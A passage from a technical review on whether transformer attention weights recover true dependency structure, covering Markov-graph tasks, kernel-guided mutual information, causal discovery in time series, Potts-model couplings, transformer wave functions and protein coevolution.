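Researchers who generate the sequences themselves know which positions depend on which, so they can compare attention with the true links instead of an estimate. Nichani and colleagues give the most detailed analysis of this kind. The claim that the gradient of attention encodes mutual information comes from their work, but it is exact for only one entry in each row of the attention matrix.

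### A task that requires the graph

Each sequence is generated from a directed graph over positions 1 to T. An arrow from j to a later position i makes j the parent of i, and a position without a parent is a root. In the main version of the task, each position has at most one parent. The graph is the same for all sequences, but the rule that turns a parent's symbol into its child's symbol changes between sequences.

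To generate a sequence, Nichani and colleagues first draw a transition matrix π, whose entry π(s′|s) is the probability that a child has symbol s′ if its parent has symbol s. They fill the positions from left to right. They draw each root's symbol from μ, the long-run symbol frequencies of a chain that follows π, and every other symbol from the row of π for its parent's symbol, except the last, which is uniformly random. The model has to predict which symbol would follow the last one under π.

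Because π is new in every sequence, the model cannot memorize it. It has to use the graph to find the positions whose parent has the same symbol as the last position, then count which symbols occur there. If each position's parent is the position before it, the solution is an induction head, a mechanism that looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

The model consists of two attention layers with one head each. Symbols and positions enter as separate one-hot vectors (a single 1, with zeros elsewhere), and each layer appends its output to each position's vector instead of adding it. The model can compute exactly what an ordinary attention-only transformer can, but it uses separate weights for positions and symbols.

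After training, only three blocks of weights are large. In the first layer, the block that relates positions to positions approximates the adjacency matrix of the graph, which has a 1 for every link and 0 elsewhere. Each position therefore copies its parent's symbol. The second layer attends equally to all positions whose copied symbol matches the last symbol in the sequence. The output averages the symbols at those positions to estimate the required row of π.

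For their proof, Nichani and colleagues keep only these blocks:

f = Xᵀ softmax( softmax(mask(A₁)) X A₂ᵀ x_T )

The rows of X are the one-hot symbols, and x_T is the last row. The inner softmax is the first layer's attention matrix. It depends only on positions, so it is the same for every sequence and one can compare it with the graph without averaging over inputs.

### What the gradient contains

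Training starts with A₁ at zero, so each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. A₂ starts as the identity matrix times a small number β₀. Training then changes A₁ while A₂ stays fixed. For row i, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −(β₀ / ST) J(aᵢ) (gᵢ + error), with J(a) = diag(a) − aaᵀ.

Here S is the number of symbols, aᵢ is row i of the attention matrix, and J is the derivative of the softmax. The error shrinks as sequences get longer. The information about the data is in g:

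gᵢⱼ = E[ Σ π(s′|s)/μ(s′) · P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) ] − 1

The sum runs over all pairs of symbols, and the expectation is over π. The ratio π(s′|s)/μ(s′) is how many times more likely s′ is after s than overall. Averaging it over the symbols that occur at j and i measures how well j can substitute for the parent of i. If the model uses j as the parent of i, it counts the pair (sⱼ, sᵢ) as an example of a transition, which improves its predictions to the extent that such pairs follow π.

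If j is the parent, the probability of the pair is μ(s)π(s′|s), and g becomes

gᵢ,ₚ₍ᵢ₎ = E[ Σ μ(s) π(s′|s)² / μ(s′) ] − 1 = I_χ²(sᵢ; sₚ₍ᵢ₎ | π),

the chi-squared mutual information between child and parent for a given π. For any other earlier position, g is not a mutual information. Nichani and colleagues show only that it cannot exceed the average of two of them:

gᵢⱼ ≤ ½ I_χ²(sᵢ; sₚ₍ᵢ₎ | π) + ½ I_χ²(sᵢ; sⱼ | π)

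Any other earlier position j is connected to i only through i's parent, so by the data processing inequality it cannot share more information with i than the parent does. Under the study's assumptions, it shares strictly less. The average is then smaller than the information the parent shares with i, so the parent has the largest entry of g. Other chains in the data do not matter, because the softmax only compares candidates for the same position.

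Take a chain of 0s and 1s in which each symbol copies the one before it, with a 10% chance of flipping. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for equal symbols and 0.2 for unequal ones. Neighbors are equal 90% of the time, so g is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.64. At distance k, the chi-squared MI is 0.64ᵏ, while g is 0.8ᵏ⁺¹:

| Distance | Probability of equal symbols | Chi-squared MI | g |
|---|---|---|---|
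| 1 (parent) | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The two columns agree only in the first row, and g falls more slowly.

The data processing inequality does not rule out a position attending to itself, because a symbol shares more information with itself than with its parent. In this chain, g is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 for j = i but only 0.64 for the parent, so the position would learn to attend to itself. The theorem's assumption that the transition matrices average to 1/S in every entry excludes such cases, because it makes g zero for j = i.

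The factor J causes attention to concentrate on the position with the largest entry in row i of g. Each gradient step changes the score for position j in proportion to aⱼ(gᵢⱼ − ḡᵢ), where ḡᵢ is the average of row i of g under the current attention weights. The parent starts with the same weight as the other positions but has an above-average entry in g, so its weight grows. The larger weight makes the next step larger, until the parent has nearly all the attention and ḡᵢ is close to the parent's entry. For a root, every entry in its row of g is zero, so its attention stays uniform.

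### The theorem and the experiments

Nichani and colleagues prove that after training, every position with a parent gives that parent an attention weight of at least 1 − O(1/T), so the shortfall from 1 is at most a constant divided by the sequence length T. The loss also approaches its minimum as sequences get longer. A separate result in the proof shows that a root that can read i positions keeps a weight close to 1/i on each of them. This bound is loose for roots near the start of the sequence.

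The theorem assumes that training uses unlimited data, updates the two layers one after the other, and leaves all other weights at zero. It covers directed links between fixed positions, but not undirected couplings or links between words in natural text.

The experiments drop several of these restrictions. Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of the two-layer model together, on sequences of 20 positions with 10 symbols. The first layer again approximated the adjacency matrix for a chain, for separate pairs and for a random graph. To quantify this, they used 20 random graphs with three symbols, in which each position had a 50% chance of being a root. The average attention weight on the true parent was 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.054 between graphs, compared with about 0.14 under uniform attention.

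They also trained a more standard transformer, which adds each layer's output to the position's vector and has a small feed-forward network between the attention layers. Its average attention in the first layer was again close to the adjacency matrix. In the random graph, however, positions without a parent attended to the first token instead of spreading their weight evenly. The first token acted as an attention sink in exactly the rows where the dependency matrix is empty.

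### Perfect learning with an imperfect score

Suppose a model has learned the binary chain perfectly. The fifth position puts all its attention on the fourth, but it shares information with all four earlier positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared MI with position 5 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Attention after perfect learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
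| Uniform attention | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The cosine similarity between the first two rows is 0.64/0.82 = 0.78, and their Pearson correlation is 0.88. Using ordinary MI instead of chi-squared MI raises the cosine only to 0.80. The similarity is below 1 entirely because of indirect dependence, which exists in the data but doesn't help a model that can already attend to the parent.

Uniform attention has a cosine of 0.90 with the same MI row, so an untrained model scores higher than a perfect one. To reach a cosine of 1, the model would have to put only 43% of its attention on the parent and spread the rest over earlier ancestors, which would make its estimate of π less accurate.

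Stronger links make the problem worse. For a position far along the chain, the cosine between perfect attention and the MI row approaches √(1 − λ⁴), where λ is 1 minus twice the flip probability. The limit is 0.99 for a flip probability of 30%, 0.77 for 10% and 0.39 for 2%. When copying is almost error-free, distant ancestors carry nearly as much information as the parent, so the MI row is nearly flat.

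The conditional MI given the other earlier positions is a better reference. For the fifth position, it is 0.15 nats with the fourth position and zero with the rest, so perfect attention gets a cosine and a correlation of 1. Ranking also works in this example because the parent has the highest MI in its row, so it comes first in both matrices.

#### Pooling sequences with different rules

The mutual information in the theorem is conditional on π, so one has to compute it among sequences with the same transition matrix and then average. Pooling all sequences first can give a very different answer. For example, half the sequences might flip each symbol with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.9. This mixture meets the theorem's assumptions about π, so with long enough sequences the model will learn to attend to the parent. For a given π, the chi-squared MI is still 0.64ᵏ.

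In the pooled data, however, a child equals its parent in 90% of cases in one half and in 10% of cases in the other, which makes 50% overall. Their pooled MI is zero. A position and its grandparent are equal in 82% of cases in both halves, because two flips cancel, so their pooled MI is 0.41. The fifth position's row is now:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
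| Chi-squared MI, pooled | 0.17 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Chi-squared MI, given π | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Perfect attention has a cosine of 0 with the pooled row and a Pearson correlation of −0.50. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the model had learned nothing, or the wrong thing. Computing MI within each sequence does not avoid the problem, because a single sequence contains only one pair of symbols for positions 4 and 5. The analyst needs many sequences that are known to follow the same rule.

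### Several parents

If a position depends on k parents, the model must match all of them at once to estimate the transition probabilities. Nichani and colleagues construct a solution with k heads in the first layer, each of which copies the symbol of a different parent. The second layer then attends to positions where all k copies match the context of the symbol to be predicted. They trained models on three such graphs, two with two parents per position and one with three, and each head attended to a different parent, as in the construction.

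Nichani and colleagues have no proof for the case where each head must learn a different parent. If all heads start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so Nichani and colleagues had to start from small random weights. A proof would have to show how these small differences grow until each head attends to its own parent.

#### Head collapse

Cheng and colleagues obtain a proof by changing the training objective. They begin with the obvious extension of the single-parent result, which is to maximize the sum of MI times attention over all heads and pairs:

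L = (1/KT) Σ I(sᵢ; sⱼ) aˡᵢⱼ

Here K is the number of heads, and aˡᵢⱼ is the weight that head l puts on position j when reading from i. Each head's term is largest when all its weight is on the position with the highest MI. That position is the same for every head, so the heads all attend to one parent and miss the others. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this using two heads on a graph with ten positions, with both ordinary and chi-squared MI.

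The objective causes this collapse. Its terms for different heads are independent, so it gives no extra reward for attending to a parent that the other heads miss, and random starting weights would not prevent the collapse. In the prediction task of Nichani and colleagues, a head improves the prediction by attending to a missed parent but adds little by attending to one that another head already covers. The heads in that task did attend to different parents, so the collapse under Cheng's first objective does not show that heads trained for prediction will also collapse.

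#### Kernel-guided mutual information

The solution of Cheng and colleagues is to give each head its own version of mutual information. Let πˡ(s′|s) be the probability that a child has symbol s′ if its l-th parent has symbol s, averaged over the other parents. For a given transition rule, the kernel-guided mutual information for head l is

Iˡ(sᵢ; sⱼ) = Σ P(sⱼ = s) πˡ(s′|s) log ( P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) / (P(sⱼ = s) P(sᵢ = s′)) ).

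The logarithm is the PMI of the two symbols. Ordinary MI weights it by how often the symbols occur together at positions j and i, while this version weights it by how often they would occur together if j were the l-th parent. The two weightings are equal when j is the l-th parent. For any other position, this version's weights differ from the actual frequencies, which lowers the score.

For example, let a binary child copy its first parent with probability 0.6, copy its second parent with probability 0.3, and otherwise be a coin flip. If the parents are independent and fair, the child equals the first parent 80% of the time and the second 65% of the time. In nats, this gives:

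| | First parent | Second parent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MI, either head | 0.193 | 0.046 |
| Kernel-guided MI, head 1 | 0.193 | 0.139 |
| Kernel-guided MI, head 2 | −0.015 | 0.046 |

Both heads attend to the first parent with ordinary mutual information. With the kernel-guided version, the second head attends more to the second parent, even though the first parent carries four times as much information.

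Cheng and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on this objective converges to the global optimum, and that each head then puts nearly all its attention on its own parent. The number of steps grows no faster than T² log T and is inversely proportional to the gap between the best and second-best candidate parents, so near-ties slow training. The proof that the best candidate is the true parent covers only the version of the objective with the logarithm. For variants based on other divergences, including chi-squared, the evidence is experimental.

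The sequences in the experiments used three symbols and came from a graph with two roots and eight other positions, each with two parents. The attention of two heads converged to the true adjacency matrix. Cheng and colleagues also compared their method with five standard algorithms for recovering graphs, on five datasets of 10,000 sequences. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported links that are true) and recall (the share of true links that are found). A perfect score is 1. Their method and two of the standard algorithms, hill climbing and A* search, scored 1.000, and the other three scored between 0.210 and 0.581. The transformer took 0.057 seconds, while hill climbing and A* search took about 1.1 seconds each.

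In another graph, three positions had only one parent. At two of them, both heads attended to the parent, while at the third, one head attended to the parent and the other spread its attention over unrelated positions. Averaging the heads would show a clear link at the first two positions and a weaker one at the third, although the true structure is equally simple at all three.

The method is a graph-recovery algorithm that uses attention weights as its variables. The transformer never predicts a symbol, and its attention does not depend on the input. The objective already contains estimates of the dependence between every pair and of each parent's effect, and the guarantee assumes that these estimates are accurate. The method's success in placing attention on the right parents is therefore not evidence that a transformer trained to predict text or proteins would divide parents among its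 heads in the same way.

### Dependence that no pair shows

Both theories rely on information between pairs of positions, and there is none when a dependence exists only among three or more positions, as with two digits and the last digit of their sum. In the binary version, exclusive or, let a and b be fair coin flips, and let c be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal, with a 10% chance of error. Neither a nor b alone shares any information with c, but the chi-squared MI between a and c given b is 0.64, the same as between neighbors in the binary chain.

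The kernel-guided version does not solve this problem. The probability of each value of c, averaged over b, is 0.5 whatever a is, so π¹ and π² are identical and the score is zero for both parents. Cheng and colleagues assume that the parents' effects are distinct after this averaging, which rules out exclusive or. Nichani and colleagues' construction does cover exclusive or, because the second layer compares pairs of parent symbols. But their experiments used randomly drawn transition probabilities, which almost never cancel exactly.

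### Time series and the effect of depth

One can find dependencies that no pair shows by asking how the prediction changes when one input changes and all the others stay the same. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, apply this idea to time series, where the question is which past values of which variables directly affect the present value of each variable. For variable i at time t and variable j at ℓ steps earlier, they define

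H = E[ ( ∂ log p(xᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂xⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ )² ],

the average squared sensitivity of the predicted distribution to that input. They prove that H is positive exactly when the past value is a direct cause. The proof assumes that all causes act with a delay and lie within the time window, that hidden influences do not link the target to variables that are not its causes, and that no effects cancel exactly.

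H is zero exactly when the target is independent of the input given all other past values, so it detects only direct dependence. If each value of a single series is 0.8 times the previous value plus Gaussian noise, the squared correlation with the value k steps earlier is 0.64ᵏ, the same decline as in the binary chain. But the derivative of the best prediction is 0.8 for the previous value and 0 for all earlier ones. Sensitivity can also reveal joint effects. If the target is the product of two independent inputs plus noise, and both inputs average zero, the target's correlation with each input is zero, but its derivative with respect to one input is the value of the other.

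#### Design and results

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known causes. The basic datasets had 10 variables, delays of up to five steps and about three causes per variable. Variants had up to 100 variables or delays of up to 50 steps, as well as nonlinear effects, hidden variables and causes that changed over time. Most tests used 50,000 to one million time steps. The transformers had one or four layers with four heads each, and learned only to predict the next values. Each token was the value of one variable at one time, so an attention weight between tokens corresponds directly to a possible cause.

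Wang and colleagues estimated sensitivity with layer-wise relevance propagation, a variant of the gradient that traces a prediction back through all layers to the inputs. They averaged the absolute values of the results over the data and selected the highest-scoring inputs for each variable. The table gives F1 scores for this method and two standard ones: VAR-LiNGAM, which assumes linear effects, and a version of PCMCI that tests partial correlations.

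| Effects in the data | Transformer, gradient-based | PCMCI | VAR-LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Monotonic | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Neural network, noise added | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Neural network, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

Random guessing scored 0.05. The transformer was the most consistent of the three but was far from recovering the nonlinear graphs. More data helped when the causes changed over time. With two graphs in one series, F1 rose from 0.62 at 50,000 steps to 0.79 at one million, but with ten graphs it rose only from 0.20 to 0.25.

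The selection rule accounts for some of the errors. In the linear data, the transformer found every true link and added 2.7 false ones on average. Choosing three causes for each of ten variables gives 30 links, but the graphs had only about 27, so the rule made about three false links unavoidable. The rule also explains why F1 fell to 0.86, 0.80 and 0.60 with 3, 5 and 10 hidden variables. Recall stayed at 1.00, and the number of false links matches what 30 selections must produce when fewer true links remain among the observed variables. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the decline to spurious links that the transformer learned. A measure without a fixed number of selections, such as AUROC, would show whether the ranking of links got worse.

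The theorem concerns the true conditional distribution, so any model that fits this distribution well, not only the transformer named in the paper's title, will have the right sensitivities. Wang and colleagues found that a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the series, performed about as well as the transformer in many settings. On a benchmark derived from real data, a plain two-layer network had a higher AUROC than the transformer for air quality (0.91 against 0.87) and medical data (0.87 against 0.72), and a lower one for traffic (0.63 against 0.70).

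#### Attention against gradients

Wang and colleagues also tried to read the graph from the attention weights. In one-layer transformers, this recovered the causes much more accurately and agreed better with the gradient-based scores than in deep ones, where the attention weights revealed little about the graph. Yet the deep models had learned more than shallow ones in the nonlinear and long-delay settings, where the gradient-based scores recovered the causes more accurately from the deep models.

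The two-layer model of Nichani and colleagues shows how this can happen. Its first layer's attention matches the graph because each position's vector still contains only its own symbol. That layer copies each parent's symbol to its child. In the second layer, the last position attends to positions whose copied symbol matches its own, and none of these positions is its parent. Averaged over many sequences, the second layer's weights are about equal for all positions that have a parent, so they reveal almost nothing about which positions are the parents.

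A four-layer model can repeat this copying several times, and information can also bypass attention through the connections that carry each position's vector from layer to layer. Gradients account for all these routes. To check that they reflect the model's behavior, Wang and colleagues shifted each input by one standard deviation and measured how much the predictions changed. The changes correlated strongly with the gradient-based scores, especially for linear data, where the model had learned the causes more accurately. However, the transformer tended to assign more influence to the latest time step even when the true causes lay further back, so these scores were also biased toward recent inputs.

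## Samples from a physical model with known couplings

In the models that physicists use for magnets, two sites influence each other equally, so there are no arrows like those in the previous section. Samples from such a model also let one compare attention with a known truth, here a symmetric matrix of couplings. These couplings differ from the mutual information between sites, and a transformer that predicts perfectly should match the couplings.

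### The Potts model

The Potts model describes L sites, each of which is in one of C states. A coupling matrix J sets which pairs of sites interact directly and how strongly. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal inference of a generalised Potts model by single-layer transformers*, add a second matrix U, which sets how well any two states go together. The probability of a whole sequence s is then

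P(s) = (1/Z) exp( β Σ Jᵢⱼ U(sᵢ, sⱼ) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of sites. The inverse temperature β scales all couplings together, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the ordinary Potts model, U is the identity matrix, so two sites interact only when they are in the same state. With two states this becomes the Ising model, whose sites are spins that point up or down.

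Most entries of J can be zero even when almost no entries of the MI matrix are, because MI also includes indirect dependence. *From Principal Component to Direct Coupling Analysis of Coevolution in Proteins* makes this point for Potts models fitted to protein families. In a network, several indirect paths can together produce more dependence than a direct coupling.

Suppose two spins A and B do not interact with each other, but each interacts with all of four other spins, numbered 1 to 4. All eight couplings are equally strong, so that two spins joined by one of them and by nothing else would agree 75% of the time. In the whole network, the pairs agree more often than that:

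| Pair | Direct coupling | Number of pairs | Agreement | MI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | no | 1 | 89% | 0.34 |
| A or B with one of 1–4 | yes | 8 | 85% | 0.28 |
| Two of 1–4 | no | 6 | 78% | 0.17 |

Spins A and B have the highest mutual information of any pair, but they are not coupled. The data processing inequality allows this because no single spin separates A from B. A and B are independent given all four middle spins, which together carry at least as much information about A as B does.

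### Masked prediction and factored attention

Rende and colleagues train transformers by masked prediction: they hide one site and have the model predict its state from all the others. The Potts model provides the exact answer. When every site except i is known, all terms that do not involve i cancel, which leaves

P(sᵢ = a | other sites) = exp( β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ U(a, sⱼ) ) / Σ_b exp( β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ U(b, sⱼ) ).

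In the example, each middle spin that points up triples the odds that A points up, and each one that points down divides them by three. If two point up and two point down, the chance that A points up is exactly 50%, whichever way B points.

This formula is a softmax over the possible states, applied to a weighted sum over positions. Factored attention computes the same thing. Its weights depend only on the positions i and j and not on the tokens there, and the score for state a at the masked site is

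hᵢ(a) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V(a, sⱼ),

where A is the attention matrix and V the value map. With V = U and A = βJ, the softmax of h is the Potts formula. In standard attention, by contrast, queries and keys come from vectors that combine token and position, so the weight between two sites changes with their states even though the coupling does not.

#### Pseudo-likelihood

The training loss also has a counterpart in statistics. Fitting a Potts model by maximum likelihood requires Z, a sum over all possible sequences. For 20 sites with 20 states there are about 10²⁶ of them. Pseudo-likelihood avoids this sum by replacing the probability of the sequence with a product of conditional probabilities:

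PL(s) = Π P(sᵢ | other sites)

Computing each factor requires a sum over only the 20 states of one site. The masked-prediction loss is the average of −log P(sᵢ | other sites) over sites and sequences, which is the negative log pseudo-likelihood divided by L. Training factored attention on this loss is therefore the same optimization as fitting the Potts model by pseudo-likelihood. Statisticians had proved that pseudo-likelihood estimates converge to the true parameters as the number of samples grows, so the estimates from factored attention do too.

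The data determine only the product of A and V, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. A comparison of A with J should therefore use a score that does not depend on scale, such as a correlation.

#### Couplings or mutual information as the reference

In the six-spin example, factored attention can reproduce the couplings exactly. To predict A, it puts a weight of 1/4 on each middle spin and none on B. To predict a middle spin, it puts 1/4 on A, 1/4 on B, and the remaining 1/2 on the masked spin itself, where it has no effect because Rende and colleagues represent the mask by a vector of zeros. Off the diagonal, this attention matrix has a Pearson correlation of 1 with J but only 0.72 with the MI matrix.

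As in the binary chain, attention proportional to the MI would predict worse. Its largest weight in A's row would be on B. With two middle spins up, two down and B up, it would put the chance that A points up above the correct 50%, because it would add B's influence to that of the middle spins, which already account for it. As training brings attention closer to J, its match with raw MI can fall, so a lower match can be a sign of better learning.

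### How well transformers recover the couplings

Rende and colleagues generated 3,000 sequences of 20 sites with 20 states. The entries of J were 0 or 1, and those of U were random numbers from a normal distribution. They chose β so that two sequences differed at 30% of their sites on average, which is typical of protein families. They then trained factored attention and standard transformers with one to three layers and a single head:

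| Model | Prediction loss | Match between attention and J |
|---|---|---|
| Factored attention, one layer | reaches the optimum | perfect |
| Standard, one layer | stays above the optimum | partial |
| Standard, three layers | better than one standard layer | no single map to compare |

They also tracked the reconstruction error (J − A)² during training, but report it only as curves. For the three-layer transformer, they averaged the attention maps of the last two layers, noting that there is no straightforward way to collapse several nonlinear layers into one map. As with the deep time-series models, a poor match between this average and J is weak evidence of what the model has learned. The three-layer transformer made better predictions than the one-layer transformer, whose attention is easier to read.

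In a further test, Rende and colleagues gradually mixed position information back into the values and the tokens back into the attention weights. The loss was lowest with no mixing.

Factored attention needs only 3,000 sequences partly because it uses the same V for every pair of sites. Estimating MI requires filling a separate 400-cell table for each pair, with an error of up to 0.06 nats per pair according to the bias formula given earlier. A Potts model with a separate 20 × 20 coupling table for every pair would have 76,000 parameters, while A and V together have 800 entries.

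With very little data, more sequences can make predictions worse. Rende and colleagues calculated the test error for a simplified version of the task, in which the sites take continuous values and the model predicts one site from the rest by linear regression. The error rises until the number of sequences equals the number of sites, then falls. At the peak, the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, including the randomness in a site that the other sites can't predict. Simulations with Potts sequences showed a similar peak at a different number of sequences. The main experiment used 150 sequences per site, which is far past the peak.

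#### Attention across a phase transition

In *Attention to Order*, Özönder (2025) trained standard one-layer transformers with four heads on 80 × 80 grids from the Ising model, in which each spin interacts with its nearest neighbors. Most spins align below a critical temperature of about 2.27. Özönder trained a separate model at each of 29 temperatures, using 100 grids per temperature, and measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when the weight is concentrated on a few pairs. The entropy rose sharply near the critical temperature. Özönder did not compare the models' attention with J.

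Only β changes across these temperatures, so the jump in attention entropy cannot come from a change in the couplings J. If each spin attended equally to its four neighbors, the entropy would be about 10.2 nats at every temperature, compared with 17.5 for uniform attention. The jump shows that attention in these models depended on the amount of order in the data. This makes attention useful for locating the transition, but it does not show that the models had learned the couplings.

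### What the exact match requires

Factored attention matches the Potts model only under certain conditions. The sites must interact only in pairs, and all pairs must share the same U. No site may have its own bias toward certain states, because the formula for h has no term for one. If A comes from a softmax, the couplings must also have the same sign, because a softmax produces only positive weights. The algebra assumes that all sites but one are visible, and exact recovery requires unlimited data and training that reaches the minimum of the loss.

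Adding heads relaxes the condition on U. Each head has its own A and V, so the sum over heads can represent couplings whose table of preferred states differs between pairs. But then no single head's attention matrix equals J.

The restriction to pairs is harder to remove. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) generated 25,600 sequences in which sites interact only in groups of four. One layer of factored attention reached the loss of the best pairwise approximation and improved no further. Its attention matrix then describes the pairwise model closest to the data, although the process that generated the data has no pairwise couplings.

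Additional layers can represent interactions among more sites if the model squares each layer's output before passing it on. One layer adds up contributions from single sites. Squaring that sum produces products of two sites, which the second layer can use to predict a third. Every further layer doubles the number of sites in a product, so n layers can represent interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 sites. Two layers would therefore be enough for the exclusive-or example, which is an interaction among three sites. In the experiment, two layers reached the best approximation possible with three-site interactions, and three layers learned the four-site interactions in full.

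The last layer changed first, while the loss levelled off at that of the best pairwise model. The earlier layers changed later, as the model learned interactions among larger groups of variables. An attention map from early in training may therefore fit pairwise statistics better than one from later, when the model is more accurate.

Natural text also contains interactions among more than two tokens. Rende and colleagues built synthetic copies of a Wikipedia dataset that preserve interactions only up to a chosen group size. They trained a BERT-like transformer on the original text and tested it on these copies during training. Its loss on the copies limited to small groups leveled off after about 60 passes through the data, but its loss on the copies that include larger groups kept falling.

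### Transformer wave functions

Transformers can also represent quantum systems. The wave function Ψ of a quantum magnet assigns a complex number to every configuration of its spins, and |Ψ|² is proportional to the probability of observing that configuration. Physicists look for the ground state, the wave function with the lowest energy. Because 36 spins already have 69 billion configurations, physicists often use a neural network to compute Ψ and adjust its weights to lower the energy. In a transformer wave function, the network is a transformer whose tokens are usually small square patches of spins.

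The network trains on configurations sampled from its own current |Ψ|² rather than from a fixed dataset, so the natural reference for its attention is the dependence between spins in the ground state it approximates.

#### An exactly solvable ground state

In *Are queries and keys always relevant?*, Rende and Viteritti (2024) worked out what the attention should be for the Shastry–Sutherland model in a case with a known solution. The model is a square lattice of spins with interactions of strength J between nearest neighbors and J′ along some of the diagonals. When J′ is strong enough, each spin in the ground state pairs with one diagonal neighbor. The two spins in a pair always point in opposite directions, and different pairs are independent.

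Rende and Viteritti divide the lattice into patches of 2 × 2 spins. Each patch contains one complete pair and two spins whose partners are in other patches. They show that one layer of factored attention with two heads can represent this ground state exactly, if simple functions replace some of the transformer's other components. For each patch, the first head attends only to the patch itself, and the second attends only to the patch that contains the partner of a particular corner spin. In this solution, attention therefore connects only patches with correlated spins.

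This attention does not match the interactions that define the physical system. Adjacent patches interact through J, but the attention weight between them is zero because this interaction produces no correlation in the ground state. In the Potts model, J appears directly in the formula for the probabilities. In a quantum system, the interactions determine the ground state only through energy minimization, so the dependencies in that state can differ from the interactions.

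Every spin here has exactly one partner, so there are no indirect correlations. We therefore can't use this example to determine whether attention in a more complicated ground state should follow all correlations or only direct dependence.

#### Attention after training

Rende and Viteritti then trained transformers on the J₁–J₂ Heisenberg model, in which nearest and next-nearest neighbors interact and no simple exact solution is available. They compared factored attention with two mechanisms whose weights can depend on the spins. On a 10 × 10 lattice, factored attention reached an energy of −0.49718 per spin in 12.5 hours. The other two reached −0.49703 and −0.49711 in 28 hours, so letting the weights depend on the spins brought no benefit.

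They also examined one-layer models on a 6 × 6 lattice. In the model with standard softmax attention, the attention maps for three spin configurations differed before training and were practically identical afterward. Training thus produced nearly factored attention without a constraint requiring it. However, the maps covered only nine patches and were averaged over ten heads, which can hide differences within single heads.

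Rende and Viteritti explain the result by the decay of correlations with distance. If distant spins are nearly independent, the weights between them should be close to zero whatever values the spins take. This explains the small weights between distant patches but does not determine the weights between nearby ones. They add that the argument may fail for text, where correlations can extend over very long distances.

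#### Averages over heads

Viteritti, Rende and colleagues studied the Shastry–Sutherland model at J/J′ = 0.8, where the ground state no longer consists of independent pairs, in *Transformer Wave Function for two dimensional frustrated magnets* (2025). They used factored attention with four layers of 12 heads each on a 14 × 14 lattice. They averaged the absolute values of all 48 attention maps because the weights could be negative. The average declined regularly with distance. It also had the lattice's rotational symmetry, which the individual maps lacked and the architecture did not impose on the weights.

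The average is thus closer to the physics than any single head, but the evidence that it matches the correlations is indirect. Viteritti and colleagues did not compute a similarity score between the map and the spin correlations, and a shared decline with distance is weak evidence by itself. The map's symmetry may also come partly from the training procedure. They summed the wave function over rotated and reflected versions of each configuration, so no orientation has an advantage. Heads that point in different directions can then average to a symmetric map.

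*Quantum Phase Recognition via Quantum Attention Mechanism* (2026) computes a correlation length from the attention matrix of a model that recognizes quantum phases. This length changed with the phase, but the paper distinguishes it from a physical correlation length because it measures how much importance the model gives to different distances, not how strongly the spins fluctuate together.

#### Distance built into the architecture

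On large lattices, a model trained from random initial parameters has difficulty learning the decline with distance. *Approaching the Thermodynamic Limit with Neural-Network Quantum States* (Viteritti, Rende and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies each attention weight by a factor proportional to exp(−γd), where d is the distance and each head learns its own γ. This made training possible on lattices of up to 42 × 42 spins. *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States* (2026) uses the same factor, and *Quasi-long-range order in the quantum XY model on Sierpiński gaskets* (2026) applies a distance-dependent factor to fractal lattices.

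In such models, a decline of attention with distance is not evidence of learning. Viteritti and colleagues start with γ = 3, so each unit of distance divides the factor by about 20 before training begins. Comparisons therefore need an untrained or distance-matched baseline.

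## Protein sequences: attention, coevolution and contacts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Nobody knows the true couplings between its positions, as one does for sequences sampled from a Potts model, but experiments have revealed the folded shapes of many proteins. Work on proteins therefore deals with three matrices:

| Matrix | Source | Entry (i, j) |
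|---|---|---|
| Attention matrix | a model reading the sequence | how much position i draws from position j |
| Coevolution matrix | an alignment of related sequences | how strongly the amino acids at i and j depend on each other |
| Contact map | a solved structure | 1 if i and j touch, otherwise 0 |

Most studies compare attention with the contact map. A good match does not show that attention follows coevolution, because the coevolution matrix and the contact map overlap only partly, and a model might locate contacts in some other way.

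### From an alignment to a coevolution matrix

*Mutual information and variants for protein domain-domain contact prediction* explains that when two amino acids touch, a change in the size, shape or chemistry of one often requires a compensating change in the other. Suppose a positively charged lysine (K) sits next to a negatively charged glutamate (E), and the two attract each other. If the lysine mutates to glutamate, the two glutamates repel each other and the fold becomes less stable. If the original glutamate then mutates to lysine, the attraction is restored. Natural selection favors proteins with both mutations over proteins with only one, so among related species the pairs K–E and E–K are common while K–K and E–E are rare.

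To measure this coevolution, researchers write related sequences below one another so that each column holds the same site in every protein. If half the sequences have K–E at two sites and the other half have E–K, the mutual information between the two columns is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Repeating the calculation for every pair of columns gives the coevolution matrix. A Potts model fitted to the alignment gives a 20 × 20 table of couplings w(a, b) for each pair of sites instead, which one usually reduces to a single score:

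cᵢⱼ = √( Σ wᵢⱼ(a, b)² )

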